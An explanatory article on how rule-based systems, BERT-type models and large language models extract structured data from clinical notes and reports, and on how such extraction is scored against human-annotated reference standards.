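# How accurately language models extract information from clinical notes and reports

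## What does it mean to extract information from a clinical note?

Clinical information extraction means converting free text in a patient's record into defined, structured data, such as a start date in a date column, a drug code in a drug column, or a yes or no answer to a set question. Part of the record is structured from the start. *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* (Livieratos, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives diagnosis codes and medication lists as examples, and says that clinicians still use prose for histories, symptoms, care plans and anything else the standard codes cannot convey.

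A clinical note is what a doctor or nurse writes about a visit, an admission or a discharge. It covers why the patient came, past illnesses, family history, current drugs, the examination and the plan. A radiology report describes the findings on a scan and gives an overall impression, often with a comparison to an earlier scan. A pathology report describes a tissue sample, and for a tumour it usually gives the type, grade and size, and whether cancer cells reach the edge of the specimen. Professionals write these documents for one another, so abbreviations and clipped sentences are common. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with "Pt", which can stand for patient, prothrombin time, physical therapy or posterior tibial.

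A clinician can read any one of these documents, but collecting the same fact from fifty thousand of them is hard. A researcher may want the greatest thickness of the carotid artery wall from every ultrasound report, a case that *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. A cancer registry needs the same items for every tumour in its region, under one set of definitions. A hospital may want to know what share of its patients with a given heart condition receive the recommended drug. A database query can't extract these answers from prose. The traditional method is abstraction, in which a trained abstractor reads the chart and fills in the fields by hand. According to Chen and colleagues, many projects still depend on it.

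### A note in three sentences

Take an invented note:

> Denies chest pain. Mother had breast cancer at 52. Started metoprolol 25 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation in March.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm, and metoprolol is a drug that slows the heart. A keyword search over this note would return a symptom, two diseases and a drug, but the patient doesn't have the symptom and has only one of the diseases, atrial fibrillation.

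| Words in the note | Type | Context that matters | What the database should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | problem | "Denies" | Patient reports no chest pain |
| breast cancer | problem | "Mother", "at 52" | Family history: mother, age 52. Nothing under the patient's own diagnoses |
| metoprolol | drug | "Started", "25 mg", "twice daily", "in March" | New drug, 25 mg twice a day, start date in March |
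| atrial fibrillation | problem | "for" | Patient has the condition, and it is the reason for the drug. Date of onset unknown |

Negation is common in clinical notes because clinicians routinely record what they looked for and did not find. Software that ignored it would record many illnesses that patients do not have. In *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), a physician annotated 90 emergency department reports on patients with respiratory diagnoses and marked 773 of 1,620 mentions of relevant conditions as negated. Negation was similarly common in a larger collection, the outpatient notes used for training in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024). Annotators marked 85,457 mentions of medical problems in those notes and drew 46,218 links between a problem and a word negating it.

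Identifying the person a mention concerns is less often an issue, though it can be more important. The physician in the ConText study attributed only 8 of the 1,620 mentions to somebody other than the patient. But those mentions came from emergency reports on breathing trouble, which probably seldom discuss relatives. In a cancer genetics clinic, the mother's diagnosis at 52 could be the most important fact in the note. *Family history extraction from synthetic clinical narratives using natural language processing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a research competition on extracting family history.

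Timing is hard to extract. "March" has no year, so the software needs the date of the note. If the clinician wrote it in February 2026, the drug started in March 2025. March is also only the start date of the metoprolol. The atrial fibrillation may go back years, so a system that copied March into a "date of diagnosis" field would record a date the note doesn't give. Some distinctions also depend on how people choose to define them. Chapman and colleagues counted a condition as historical if it began at least 14 days before the visit, which makes sense for spotting outbreaks but would be odd in a study of chronic disease.

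The parts of the dose belong together. A system that kept "25 mg" and lost "twice daily" would record half the patient's daily intake, 25 mg instead of 50 mg. The word "started" also matters, since it distinguishes a new prescription from a drug the patient has taken for a decade. One task in n2c2's *2022 Challenge* (2022), a competition for extraction software, was to find each drug in a note and decide whether the clinician was discussing a change to it.

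### Mentions, fields and patients

Extraction tasks differ in what counts as an answer. In span-level extraction, the system marks the exact words that express an item, so the output for the first sentence is "chest pain" with the label "problem". Span-level work consists mostly of two operations. Named entity recognition finds each mention, marks where it begins and ends, and assigns it a type. Relation extraction links mentions, such as "25 mg" to "metoprolol", "Denies" to "chest pain", and "Mother" to "breast cancer".

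People decide which types of information and which links to extract before any software runs. Hu and colleagues defined four main entities (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 modifiers, including negation, subject, body location, strength, frequency and route. Their scheme can link metoprolol to its strength, frequency and date. It has no link from a drug to the condition it treats, so no model following the scheme would connect "for atrial fibrillation" to metoprolol. i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2009), for an earlier competition on medication, did include the reason for a drug in the information to be extracted.

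In field-level extraction, the system gives one answer to a defined question. For example, the field "breast cancer in a first-degree relative" takes a yes or no, and for this note the answer is yes. The system doesn't have to point to the words that justify its answer, though many users want it to. Researchers and registries mostly want data in this form.

Some fields describe the patient as a whole, and a single note may not be enough to fill them in. Finding the "date of first diagnosis of atrial fibrillation" requires going through the entire record, where a cardiologist's letter may give one date and a discharge summary another. A later note may also update an earlier one, for example by recording that the patient stopped metoprolol in June. Patient-level extraction therefore requires reconciling mentions that disagree, which the other tasks do not. The software around ConText has a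 similar step even within one emergency report. It finds each mention of 55 conditions, assigns a context to each mention, combines the mentions into a single value for each condition (acute, chronic or absent), and uses those values to decide whether the patient has an acute lower respiratory illness. A mistake in an early step can carry through to that final decision.

### From rules to language models

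Early systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written patterns. Hospital text is private, so each group tested its system on its own text, and progress was hard to compare. The Boston research centre i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) changed this from 2006 by releasing notes without identifying details and inviting teams to compete on them. The first tasks covered smoking status and obesity, and later ones covered drugs. i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010) then set out three tasks: find problems, tests and treatments, classify the assertion made about each problem, and identify the relations among them. Harvard Medical School later took over the series and renamed it n2c2, for National NLP (natural language processing) Clinical Challenges. Many of the datasets researchers still use for scoring come from these competitions.

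Statistical models that learn from annotated examples gradually replaced many of the rules. From 2018 the BERT family of models became the usual starting point, and since about 2022 attention has moved to large language models (LLMs), which generate text and accept instructions in plain language. Hospitals and research groups still use all of these methods, including rules, sometimes in the same pipeline, and each processes the invented note differently.

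### A rule-based pipeline

The best-known open-source example is cTAKES, which a team at the Mayo Clinic began building in 2006. It is a chain of small components, some with hand-written rules and some with simple statistical models, each adding information for the next.

One component divides the note into three sentences by deciding which full stops end a sentence. Another splits the sentences into words and joins pieces that form a unit, such as a date or a measurement. The pipeline then reduces words to a standard form, labels them as nouns, verbs and so on, and groups them into phrases. It searches each noun phrase for terms from a medical dictionary. "Chest pain", "breast cancer" and "atrial fibrillation" match entries in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, and "metoprolol" matches one in RxNorm, a vocabulary of drugs. Each match has a standard code, so the result can be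 used in a database straight away.

The pipeline then turns to context. For negation, cTAKES uses the NegEx algorithm, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) published in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. NegEx marks a medical term as negated if a phrase from its list of negating phrases appears within five words of the term in the same sentence. A second list contains phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram-negative". ConText extends this method to identify when a finding occurred and whom it concerns, using trigger words such as "mother". cTAKES has a comparable step that labels each finding as current, past, possible or family history. Linking a dose to its drug, such as "25 mg" to "metoprolol", requires further rules.

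The method is transparent, and its weak points are easy to predict. If the clinician had typed "Denies chest pain, mother had breast cancer" as one sentence, the 2001 version of NegEx would mark the mother's breast cancer as negated. That version discards punctuation and treats "chest pain" as a single unit, so "breast cancer" falls within five words of "Denies".

Dictionary lookup also finds only terms that are in the dictionary. *Meniscus Tear Morphology and Patient Demographics as Predictors of Treatment*, a 2026 study of knee injuries, used a custom cTAKES vocabulary, which the researchers compiled from the different ways radiologists described a tear in 1,000 MRI reports.

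### A fine-tuned BERT-type model

A BERT-type model replaces most of the hand-written rules with patterns it has learned. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the original model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they selected 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, hid most of these, and trained the model to guess the originals from the words on both sides. This requires no annotation, because the original text provides the correct answers. The trained model turns each word piece into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. Other groups have pre-trained versions on biomedical and clinical text.

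Such a model needs fine-tuning before it can extract information. Fine-tuning is further training on annotated examples of the task. The developer adds one small output layer that converts each word's numbers into a label. Training software then runs the model on a sentence that people have annotated, measures how far the predicted labels are from the human ones, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the gap. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually several times. The original BERT had 110 million parameters in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

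Given the invented note, the trained model labels every word. "Chest" begins a problem, "pain" continues it, "metoprolol" is a drug, and "had" belongs to no category. A separate fine-tuned model usually handles relations, such as whether "25 mg" belongs with "metoprolol". Hu and colleagues used two different BERT models in this way. The model has learned from annotated cases, rather than from a list of rules, that "Denies" negates "chest pain". The output is labelled stretches of the original text, which a further step has to map to standard codes. If the hospital wants to extract a new kind of item, somebody has to annotate examples of it and retrain the model.

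### A prompted LLM

With an LLM, the developer can describe the task in a written prompt without changing the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples. For the invented note, a prompt might ask for every drug with its dose, frequency, start date and reason, and for every condition with the person it refers to and whether it is present. The model then writes its answer one word piece at a time.

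That answer is text, which has to be converted into fields for a database. Agrawal and colleagues, working with models from the GPT-3 family, put a single example in the prompt to show the desired layout. The example's content could even be wrong, since its purpose was to set the format. They then wrote a short program, called a resolver, to turn the output into structured data. With a well-guided prompt, the resolver could be under ten lines of code. Current systems often also impose a schema, which specifies the fields that must appear and the type of value each may hold, so that software can reject a malformed answer automatically.

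The wording of the request largely defines what the model should extract, as rules and annotation do elsewhere. One sentence in the same study describes a patient who takes coumadin and has an aspirin allergy. When asked for a list of medications, the model gave both names, which is correct if the list should include every drug mentioned but wrong if it should include only the drugs the patient takes.

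A BERT-type labeller can only mark words that are in the note, but an LLM generates its answer and can add words that are not. If a note lists metoprolol to be taken twice a day, without naming the form, an LLM could fill the drug field with "metoprolol tartrate". This would be a reasonable guess, because clinicians usually prescribe the tartrate form twice a day.

### A fine-tuned LLM

Researchers can also fine-tune a generative LLM on annotated notes, using the training method described for BERT. Hu and colleagues did this with LLaMA, a family of models whose parameters Meta makes available for download. They trained the models to return each input sentence with tags around the entities. Given the third sentence of the invented note, such a model would return it with "metoprolol" tagged as a drug and "atrial fibrillation" as a problem. For relations, the model receives the sentence with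 "metoprolol" already tagged and tags the words that modify it: "25 mg", "twice daily", and "in March".

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and adjusting all of them for every new task means storing another full copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA replaces one of these matrices, W₀, with W₀ + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Only B and A change during training. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

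The saving comes from keeping B and A narrow, with a width r that the developer chooses. A matrix of 12,288 rows and columns, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, B and A together have about 98,000. Correcting only some of the matrices this way, LoRA cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ permanently, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The method works to the extent that a new task needs only a fairly simple change to what the model already does.

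For the clinical LLaMA models, Hu, Zuo and colleagues set r to 16 and compressed the frozen parameters to save memory. They trained these models on 1,413 annotated documents, going through the set twice, compared with 20 times for their BERT models. People still had to annotate every document before training.

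## How is an extraction scored?

Testing a system also requires human annotation, whichever extraction method it uses. Researchers compare the system's answers with a reference standard, the answers human annotators gave for the same text, and count the agreements and disagreements. Nearly all published scores come from these counts. But research groups define agreement differently, so the same output can score well or poorly.

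### One condition in a thousand notes

Suppose a system answers yes or no to whether each of 1,000 notes records a certain condition. Each note is from a different patient, and 50 record the condition. The system finds 90% of those 50 and correctly answers "no" for 96% of the other 950.

| | System answers yes | System answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
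| Condition absent | 38 false positives (FP) | 912 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system found | TP / (TP + FN) | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | Share of notes without the condition that got a "no" | TN / (TN + FP) | 912/950 = 0.96 |
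| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of "yes" answers that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 45/83 = 0.54 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all notes | 957/1,000 = 0.957 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 90/133 = 0.68 |

Accuracy is close to useless here, because a system that always answered "no" would score 95%, only 0.7 percentage points less, without finding a single patient. The system's precision is 54%, since 38 of the 83 patients it lists don't have the condition. It wrongly lists only 4% of the patients without the condition, but their notes outnumber the notes with the condition 19 to 1.

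Precision therefore depends on prevalence, the share of notes that record the condition:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If half of the 1,000 notes recorded the condition, the same recall and specificity would give 450 true positives and 20 false positives, and precision would be 96%. Researchers sometimes add extra positive cases to a test set so they don't have to annotate hundreds of notes to find a handful of examples. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but the measured precision will be higher than it would be in a hospital where the condition is rare.

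Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, found a similar pattern with real notes. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each patient had lived in a care facility in the year before admission. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, human reviewers found such a stay in 48 of 1,067 notes. The model's recall was 96% and its specificity 93%. Its accuracy was also 93%, below the 95.5% it would have scored by answering "no" every time, and its precision was only 40%. The true precision was probably higher, because when the researchers later reread the disagreements that remained under a revised prompt, they found that 35 of the 41 false positives were the human reviewers' mistakes.

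F1 combines precision and recall into a score that stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 leaves out true negatives, a drawback that *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) emphasises, and it changes with prevalence because precision does. It also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A system with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.54 has the same F1, 0.68, as a system with those two figures reversed, but it misses almost half the patients. If a person is going to check every chart on the list, the system with the lower recall is much worse, because nobody checks the charts it leaves out.

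### Exact and relaxed matching

Span-level extraction has no sensible count of true negatives, because a note contains an indefinite number of word sequences that a system rightly leaves unmarked. Studies therefore mostly report precision, recall and F1. They also need a rule for spans that are nearly right. In CLEF eHealth, a series of competitions on medical text, exact F1 requires the system's span to be identical to the reference span, while overlapping F1 requires only that the two overlap.

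Suppose annotators marked four items in the invented note about metoprolol: "chest pain", "breast cancer", "metoprolol" and "atrial fibrillation". If a system marks the three conditions correctly, its score depends on how it handles "metoprolol".

| What the system marks for the drug | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|
| "metoprolol" | 4 TP, F1 1.00 | 4 TP, F1 1.00 |
| "metoprolol 25 mg" | 3 TP, 1 FP, 1 FN, F1 0.75 | 4 TP, F1 1.00 |
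| nothing | 3 TP, 1 FN, F1 0.86 | 3 TP, 1 FN, F1 0.86 |

If a system extracts a drug name with its dose when only the name was wanted, exact matching counts both a false positive and a miss, so the system would score better by ignoring the drug. This double penalty is hard to justify if a later step can easily remove the dose. Relaxed matching can be too lenient, since it would accept "fibrillation" for "atrial fibrillation", even though the missing word distinguishes the condition from ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest.

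Exact and relaxed matching can give very different scores. In *Automated Extraction of Key Entities from Non-English Mammography Reports*, an LLM working on Turkish reports had an F1 of 0.99 with relaxed matching and 0.84 with exact matching. The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, tested four LLMs on 200 outpatient documents in which people had marked 5,700 items. With exact matching, MedGemma had an F1 of 56.9% and Qwen 3 had 47.8%. With relaxed matching, Qwen 3 had 75.1% and MedGemma had 68.8%. Qwen 3 often found the right place but got the boundaries wrong. MedGemma returned only 3,750 items, which limited how much relaxed matching could raise its score.

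As a compromise, a scorer can give partial credit when spans overlap. For linking items to standard codes, Tangchitnob and colleagues divided the number of characters that the annotator's and system's spans share by the total number that either covers. If the annotator marked "T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) and the system marked "DM", the score is 2/4, or 0.5, provided the code is right.

### Dates, numbers and free text

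When scoring dates, researchers often accept answers that fall within a set number of days of the correct date. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, which covers 5,939 patients, all five models did poorly when the date had to match exactly. Accepting any date within 30 days improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open OpenAI models by about 30%.

Whether such a window is reasonable depends on what the date is for. An error of three weeks hardly affects an estimate of five-year survival, but it could place the start of treatment before the diagnosis. The window can also determine whether an event counts as found. *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival*, a study of metastatic breast cancer, counted a progression as a true positive if the software dated it within 30 days of the manual date. It counted a progression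 dated more than 30 days too early as a false positive, even though that patient's cancer did progress.

Numbers can be scored by the share of exact matches or by the size of the errors, and it helps to report both. *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* (Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with oncologists on Russian breast cancer records. For Ki-67, the percentage of tumour cells that are actively dividing, human and model agreed on 85.2% of 204 values, and the mean absolute error was only 2.6 percentage points. But the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 10.2 points, and a few values were off by as much as 40. An error of that size could move a patient from a low-risk group to a high-risk one. For the oestrogen receptor score, which runs from 0 to 8, allowing a difference of one step raised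 agreement only from 91.8% to 92.9%, so most of the disagreements were larger than one step.

Free text is the hardest to score, because two people can word the same correct answer differently. Scoring software usually ignores capitalization and extra spaces, and some researchers also accept strings that are similar enough. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, which concerns published genetics papers, counted a disease name as correct if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.85. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both strings. By that formula, "hypertension" and "hypotension" have a similarity of 0.87, so the same rule applied to clinical notes would count low blood pressure as a match for high blood pressure.

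A second LLM can instead judge answers by their meaning. In *From archive to resource* (2026), on legacy research data, a judging model graded each value as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For example, "Oral" was partially correct where the reference had "Oral Gavage" (feeding through a tube). The researchers then counted partial matches as true positives, so the final F1 doesn't distinguish them from full matches. Such leniency can raise scores greatly. For open-ended questions about scientific papers, *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) gives an average F1 of 20.7 under strict scoring, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. The lenient figure may be a fair estimate of how often the models found the information, but the strict one is more relevant if the answers have to go straight into a database.

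### Blanks, refusals and broken output

Many fields are empty for most patients, so the correct answer is often a blank. LLMs sometimes fill in a value that isn't in the note, so a system should get credit for correctly leaving a field blank. But if every correct blank counts as a match, blanks can account for almost the entire score.

Meretukov and colleagues used that rule. For the date on which a cancer returned locally, the human and the model agreed for 347 of 366 patients (94.8%), but for 346 of those patients both had left the field blank. The human, the model or both had entered a date for the other 20 patients, and they agreed on the date for only one. The researchers acknowledged that shared blanks produced most of the agreement, and they based their main conclusions on survival dates from structured records. For a field like this, it would be clearer to report separately how often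 the system correctly recognises that a value exists and how often the value is right when it does.

A score also depends on how refusals are counted. In the study by Goodman and colleagues, a safety filter blocked 3 of 1,020 notes from the University of Maryland's hospitals because they mentioned violence or self-harm, and the researchers left these notes out of the score. Three notes make little difference to a question about care facilities, but for a field such as "previous suicide attempt", the filter could block the very notes that mention one. Suppose a system refuses 10 of 50 positive notes and finds 36 of the remaining 40. Its recall is 0.90 if the refusals are left out and 0.72 if they count as misses. The database lacks those ten patients either way, so 0.72 is the more useful number.

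Output that software can't read belongs in the same category. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), which covers a public-sector task, describes a strict approach that counts an answer with a missing field or an extra column as a complete failure. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of outputs that software can parse and the share of required fields with a valid value, alongside the usual accuracy measures.

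### Averages across fields

Most systems extract several kinds of information, or fields, so a single overall score requires averaging. A micro average pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all fields and calculates one F1 from the totals. A macro average calculates F1 for each field and takes the mean, so every field has the same weight however often it occurs.

Suppose a set of notes contains 900 drug names and 100 adverse reactions. A system finds 855 of the drug names, with 45 false positives, and 40 of the reactions, with 60 false positives. The F1 is 0.95 for drugs and 0.40 for reactions. The micro average is 0.895, because nine-tenths of the items are drug names, while the macro average is 0.675. A drug safety researcher would learn little from either average and could be badly misled by the micro average.

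Real tasks are often this uneven. In the Thai documents, clinical findings made up 51% of the items and medications 8%, so even a serious failure on medications would barely lower the micro average. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, a BERT-type model had an overall F1 of 0.524 on primary care notes with exact matching, but 0.734 for drugs and 0.380 for symptoms.

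*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found that the name "macro F1" is used for two formulas. One is the mean of the F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over all classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. In one of their examples, one class has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, and the other has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02, while the second gives 0.505. They recommend the first formula. According to *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, a review of methods for finding drug side effects in text, papers seldom state which formula they used.

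*A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from Calgary, reports average scores for several open models on real hospital notes. Working from the notes, the models tried to reproduce a chart review that had recorded the other illnesses of 10,659 adults admitted to one hospital between 2017 and 2022. The last column below is a rough calculation that treats the averages as if they were for a single condition.

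| Model | Mean recall | Mean precision | False alarms for every 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | about 145 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | about 41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 24 |

The smallest model would rank first on recall alone because it reports far too many illnesses, most of them wrongly. Phi-4 makes fewer false reports but misses about one true case in five. All three models date from 2024 and are no longer current, so the table is better evidence of how precision and recall trade off than of what LLMs can do now. Martin and colleagues concluded that models already do well enough to be considered in place of some administrative data. That may be right for certain conditions, but results varied considerably between conditions, and the averages don't show which ones the models can safely be used for.

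### Many answers from few patients

A large number of scored answers can come from a small number of patients. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, researchers checked 18,875 extracted values from only 131 discharge summaries, about 144 from each. If one summary has an unusual layout, dozens of its values may be wrong for the same reason. Errors can also repeat across one patient's notes, since clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, and a system that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again.

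A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information is lost when several notes come from the same patient. With n notes, m notes per patient and a correlation ρ between the results for notes from the same patient, the notes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 1,000 notes from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 180. An accuracy of 90% would then have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, compared with 2 if the notes were treated as independent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing one note per patient or by resampling whole patients when they calculate the margin.

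### What to look for in a reported score

A score is much easier to interpret if the report gives the results for each field, the matching rule, how blanks and refusals were handled, and the prevalence of each condition. With recall, specificity and prevalence, a reader can rebuild the table of four counts and estimate precision at another hospital, assuming recall and specificity stay the same there.

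Confidence intervals matter most for rare conditions, because recall is calculated from only the positive cases. In the example of 1,000 notes, finding 45 of 50 cases gives a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Only 48 of the 1,067 notes in the Hopkins sample were positive, so the interval for its recall of 96% was 86% to 100%.

Readers also need to know exactly which model and prompts the researchers used. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 28% specified the exact model version, and 41% gave the full prompts.

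Finally, the test notes should not be used to develop the system. Chen and colleagues advise that no patient should appear in both the development and the test data. This applies to prompting as well as training, because a developer who rewrites a prompt after seeing its mistakes is fitting it to those notes. Goodman and colleagues avoided this by revising their prompt using errors from the Maryland hospitals and then testing it on the Hopkins notes, where precision rose from 40% to 52% and recall fell from 96% to 94%. Tangchitnob and colleagues kept 20 documents for development and 200 for testing, but they refined their prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then came first among the four models. They acknowledge that the prompts may have suited Gemini better than the other models.

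## How reliable is the human annotation used as the reference?

Researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 by treating the human answers as correct. But two qualified annotators often give different answers for the same note, and sometimes both miss the same fact. Such mistakes can make a model's score too low or too high, depending on how researchers built the reference standard.

### Making a reference standard

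Annotators need written guidelines, because a category such as "follow-up action" can mean different things to different doctors. *CLIP* (Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2021) describes how four physicians and a resident marked such actions in 718 hospital discharge notes, to help a patient's regular doctor find them. Under their guidelines, "See your endocrinologist as needed" doesn't count, because it asks for nothing beyond usual care. A drug simply added to the patient's list doesn't count either, but an antibiotic with an end date does, because the regular doctor will probably have to act on it.

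The annotators then practise on the same notes and compare answers. For each disagreement, Mullenbach and colleagues asked whether somebody had misapplied a rule or the rule was ambiguous. If it was ambiguous, they added a rule or an example. They dropped one rule because it was too ambiguous. It told annotators to mark only instructions specific to the patient and to skip general advice, such as calling the doctor about a fever. Instead, they used software that labelled every sentence under the headings "Discharge instructions" and "Followup instructions" as a patient instruction. The labels became more consistent, but they now include general advice.

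At least two trained people should annotate the same notes independently. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist read 100 notes and decided which of 17 features, such as weakness or falls, each note recorded. They had trained together and were given written definitions. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 decisions (90.3%).

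In this study, the neurologist settled all 165 disagreements and sided with the student in 72 of them. That is a fair number of reversals, but the researchers acknowledge that an adjudicator who hadn't already answered would have been better. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, two reviewers worked out their differences by discussion, and neither saw the software's output during the initial abstraction.

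Double annotation is expensive, so many projects do it only for a sample. Mullenbach and colleagues measured agreement on 13 of their 718 notes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, like accuracy, can be high for a rare condition simply because most answers are "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B each decide whether 100 notes record a condition.

| | B answers yes | B answers no | Total |
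|---|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| A answers no | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 93 notes, so the observed agreement is 0.93. If each had handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random, they would both say yes with probability 0.09 × 0.08 and both say no with probability 0.91 × 0.92. The sum, 0.844, is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieved:

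κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.93 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The value here is mediocre, which is fair because at least one annotator answered yes for 12 notes, but both did for only 5. If each annotator had answered yes for half of the notes, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86.

Kappa becomes unstable for very rare findings. Two annotators who each mark two notes in 100, with no overlap, agree on 96% of the notes but have a kappa of −0.02. In real notes, Hier and colleagues found raw agreement between 79% and 98% for every feature, but low or negative kappa for some of the rare ones.

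For span-level work, researchers often report F1 between two annotators, treating one as the reference for the other. Either can be the reference, because switching them swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

Annotators reached a very high kappa of 0.925 on CLIP, but this measures only their agreement on whether a sentence deserved any label. It does not measure how often two physicians chose the same one of the seven categories. A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are right, because two annotators who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly.

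### Mistakes in the human data

Some studies use data that staff entered earlier for another purpose. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used research forms that nurses and physicians had already filled in for 100 prostate cancer patients in Tübingen, Germany. The study had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fill in the same 61 fields from the German notes.

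For the 90 patients used to develop the prompts, the researchers had only spot-checked the reference values, and the model matched 83.6% of them. For the other 10 patients, a medical physicist verified the routine entries and found that about 7.5% needed correcting. The model matched 83.8% of the reference values for these patients.

The human mistakes the physicist found (the 7.5%) don't account for any of the 16% of mismatches, because the researchers scored the 10 test patients against the corrected values. Most of the mismatches are probably model errors, though 10 patients are too few for a precise estimate.

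When the reference is wrong, the model can be wrong too. One field held the date of a patient's baseline ECOG score, a rating of how well someone with cancer manages daily activities. The researchers examined 24 patients for whom staff had left this date blank and the model had supplied one. The notes contained the information for 23, so nearly all the blanks were human omissions, but the model's date was correct for only 14.

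References made for research have similar problems. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared models with a human consensus on a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses. The model and the consensus differed on about a quarter of the records. In roughly a third of those, or about one record in twelve overall, the model had correctly identified illnesses that the consensus had missed or misclassified. Hu and colleagues also found annotation errors in their data, and Goodman and colleagues traced most of their remaining false positives to mistakes by the human reviewers.

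Dates are a particular problem because the notes may be vague or contradictory. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) points out that a record may mention a past event second-hand, which makes the earliest date of a condition hard to establish. Such a field may have no single correct answer for the model to match.

### How reference errors change a model's score

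If human annotators and the model make unrelated mistakes, the model's score will usually be too low. For example, if the model is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no field and the reference is independently wrong 7.5% of the time, the model will score about 88%, and a perfect model would score 92.5%.

Mistakes shared by the annotator and the model have the opposite effect. A badly worded note may mislead both, and the model's wrong answer then counts as correct because it matches the annotation. In the same example, if all of the model's mistakes were on notes that the annotators had also got wrong, its score would be 97.5%, higher than its true accuracy.

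Researchers often try to correct the reference by rechecking only the cases where it differs from the model. *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this for an LLM system that searches patient records for radiotherapy outcomes. Across three tasks, the system disagreed with physicians' or abstractors' labels 48 times. Independent oncologists attributed 30 of these disagreements to errors in the labels and 13 to errors by the model, and couldn't decide on 5. For jawbone damage, the largest task, the model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 95.2% after this review.

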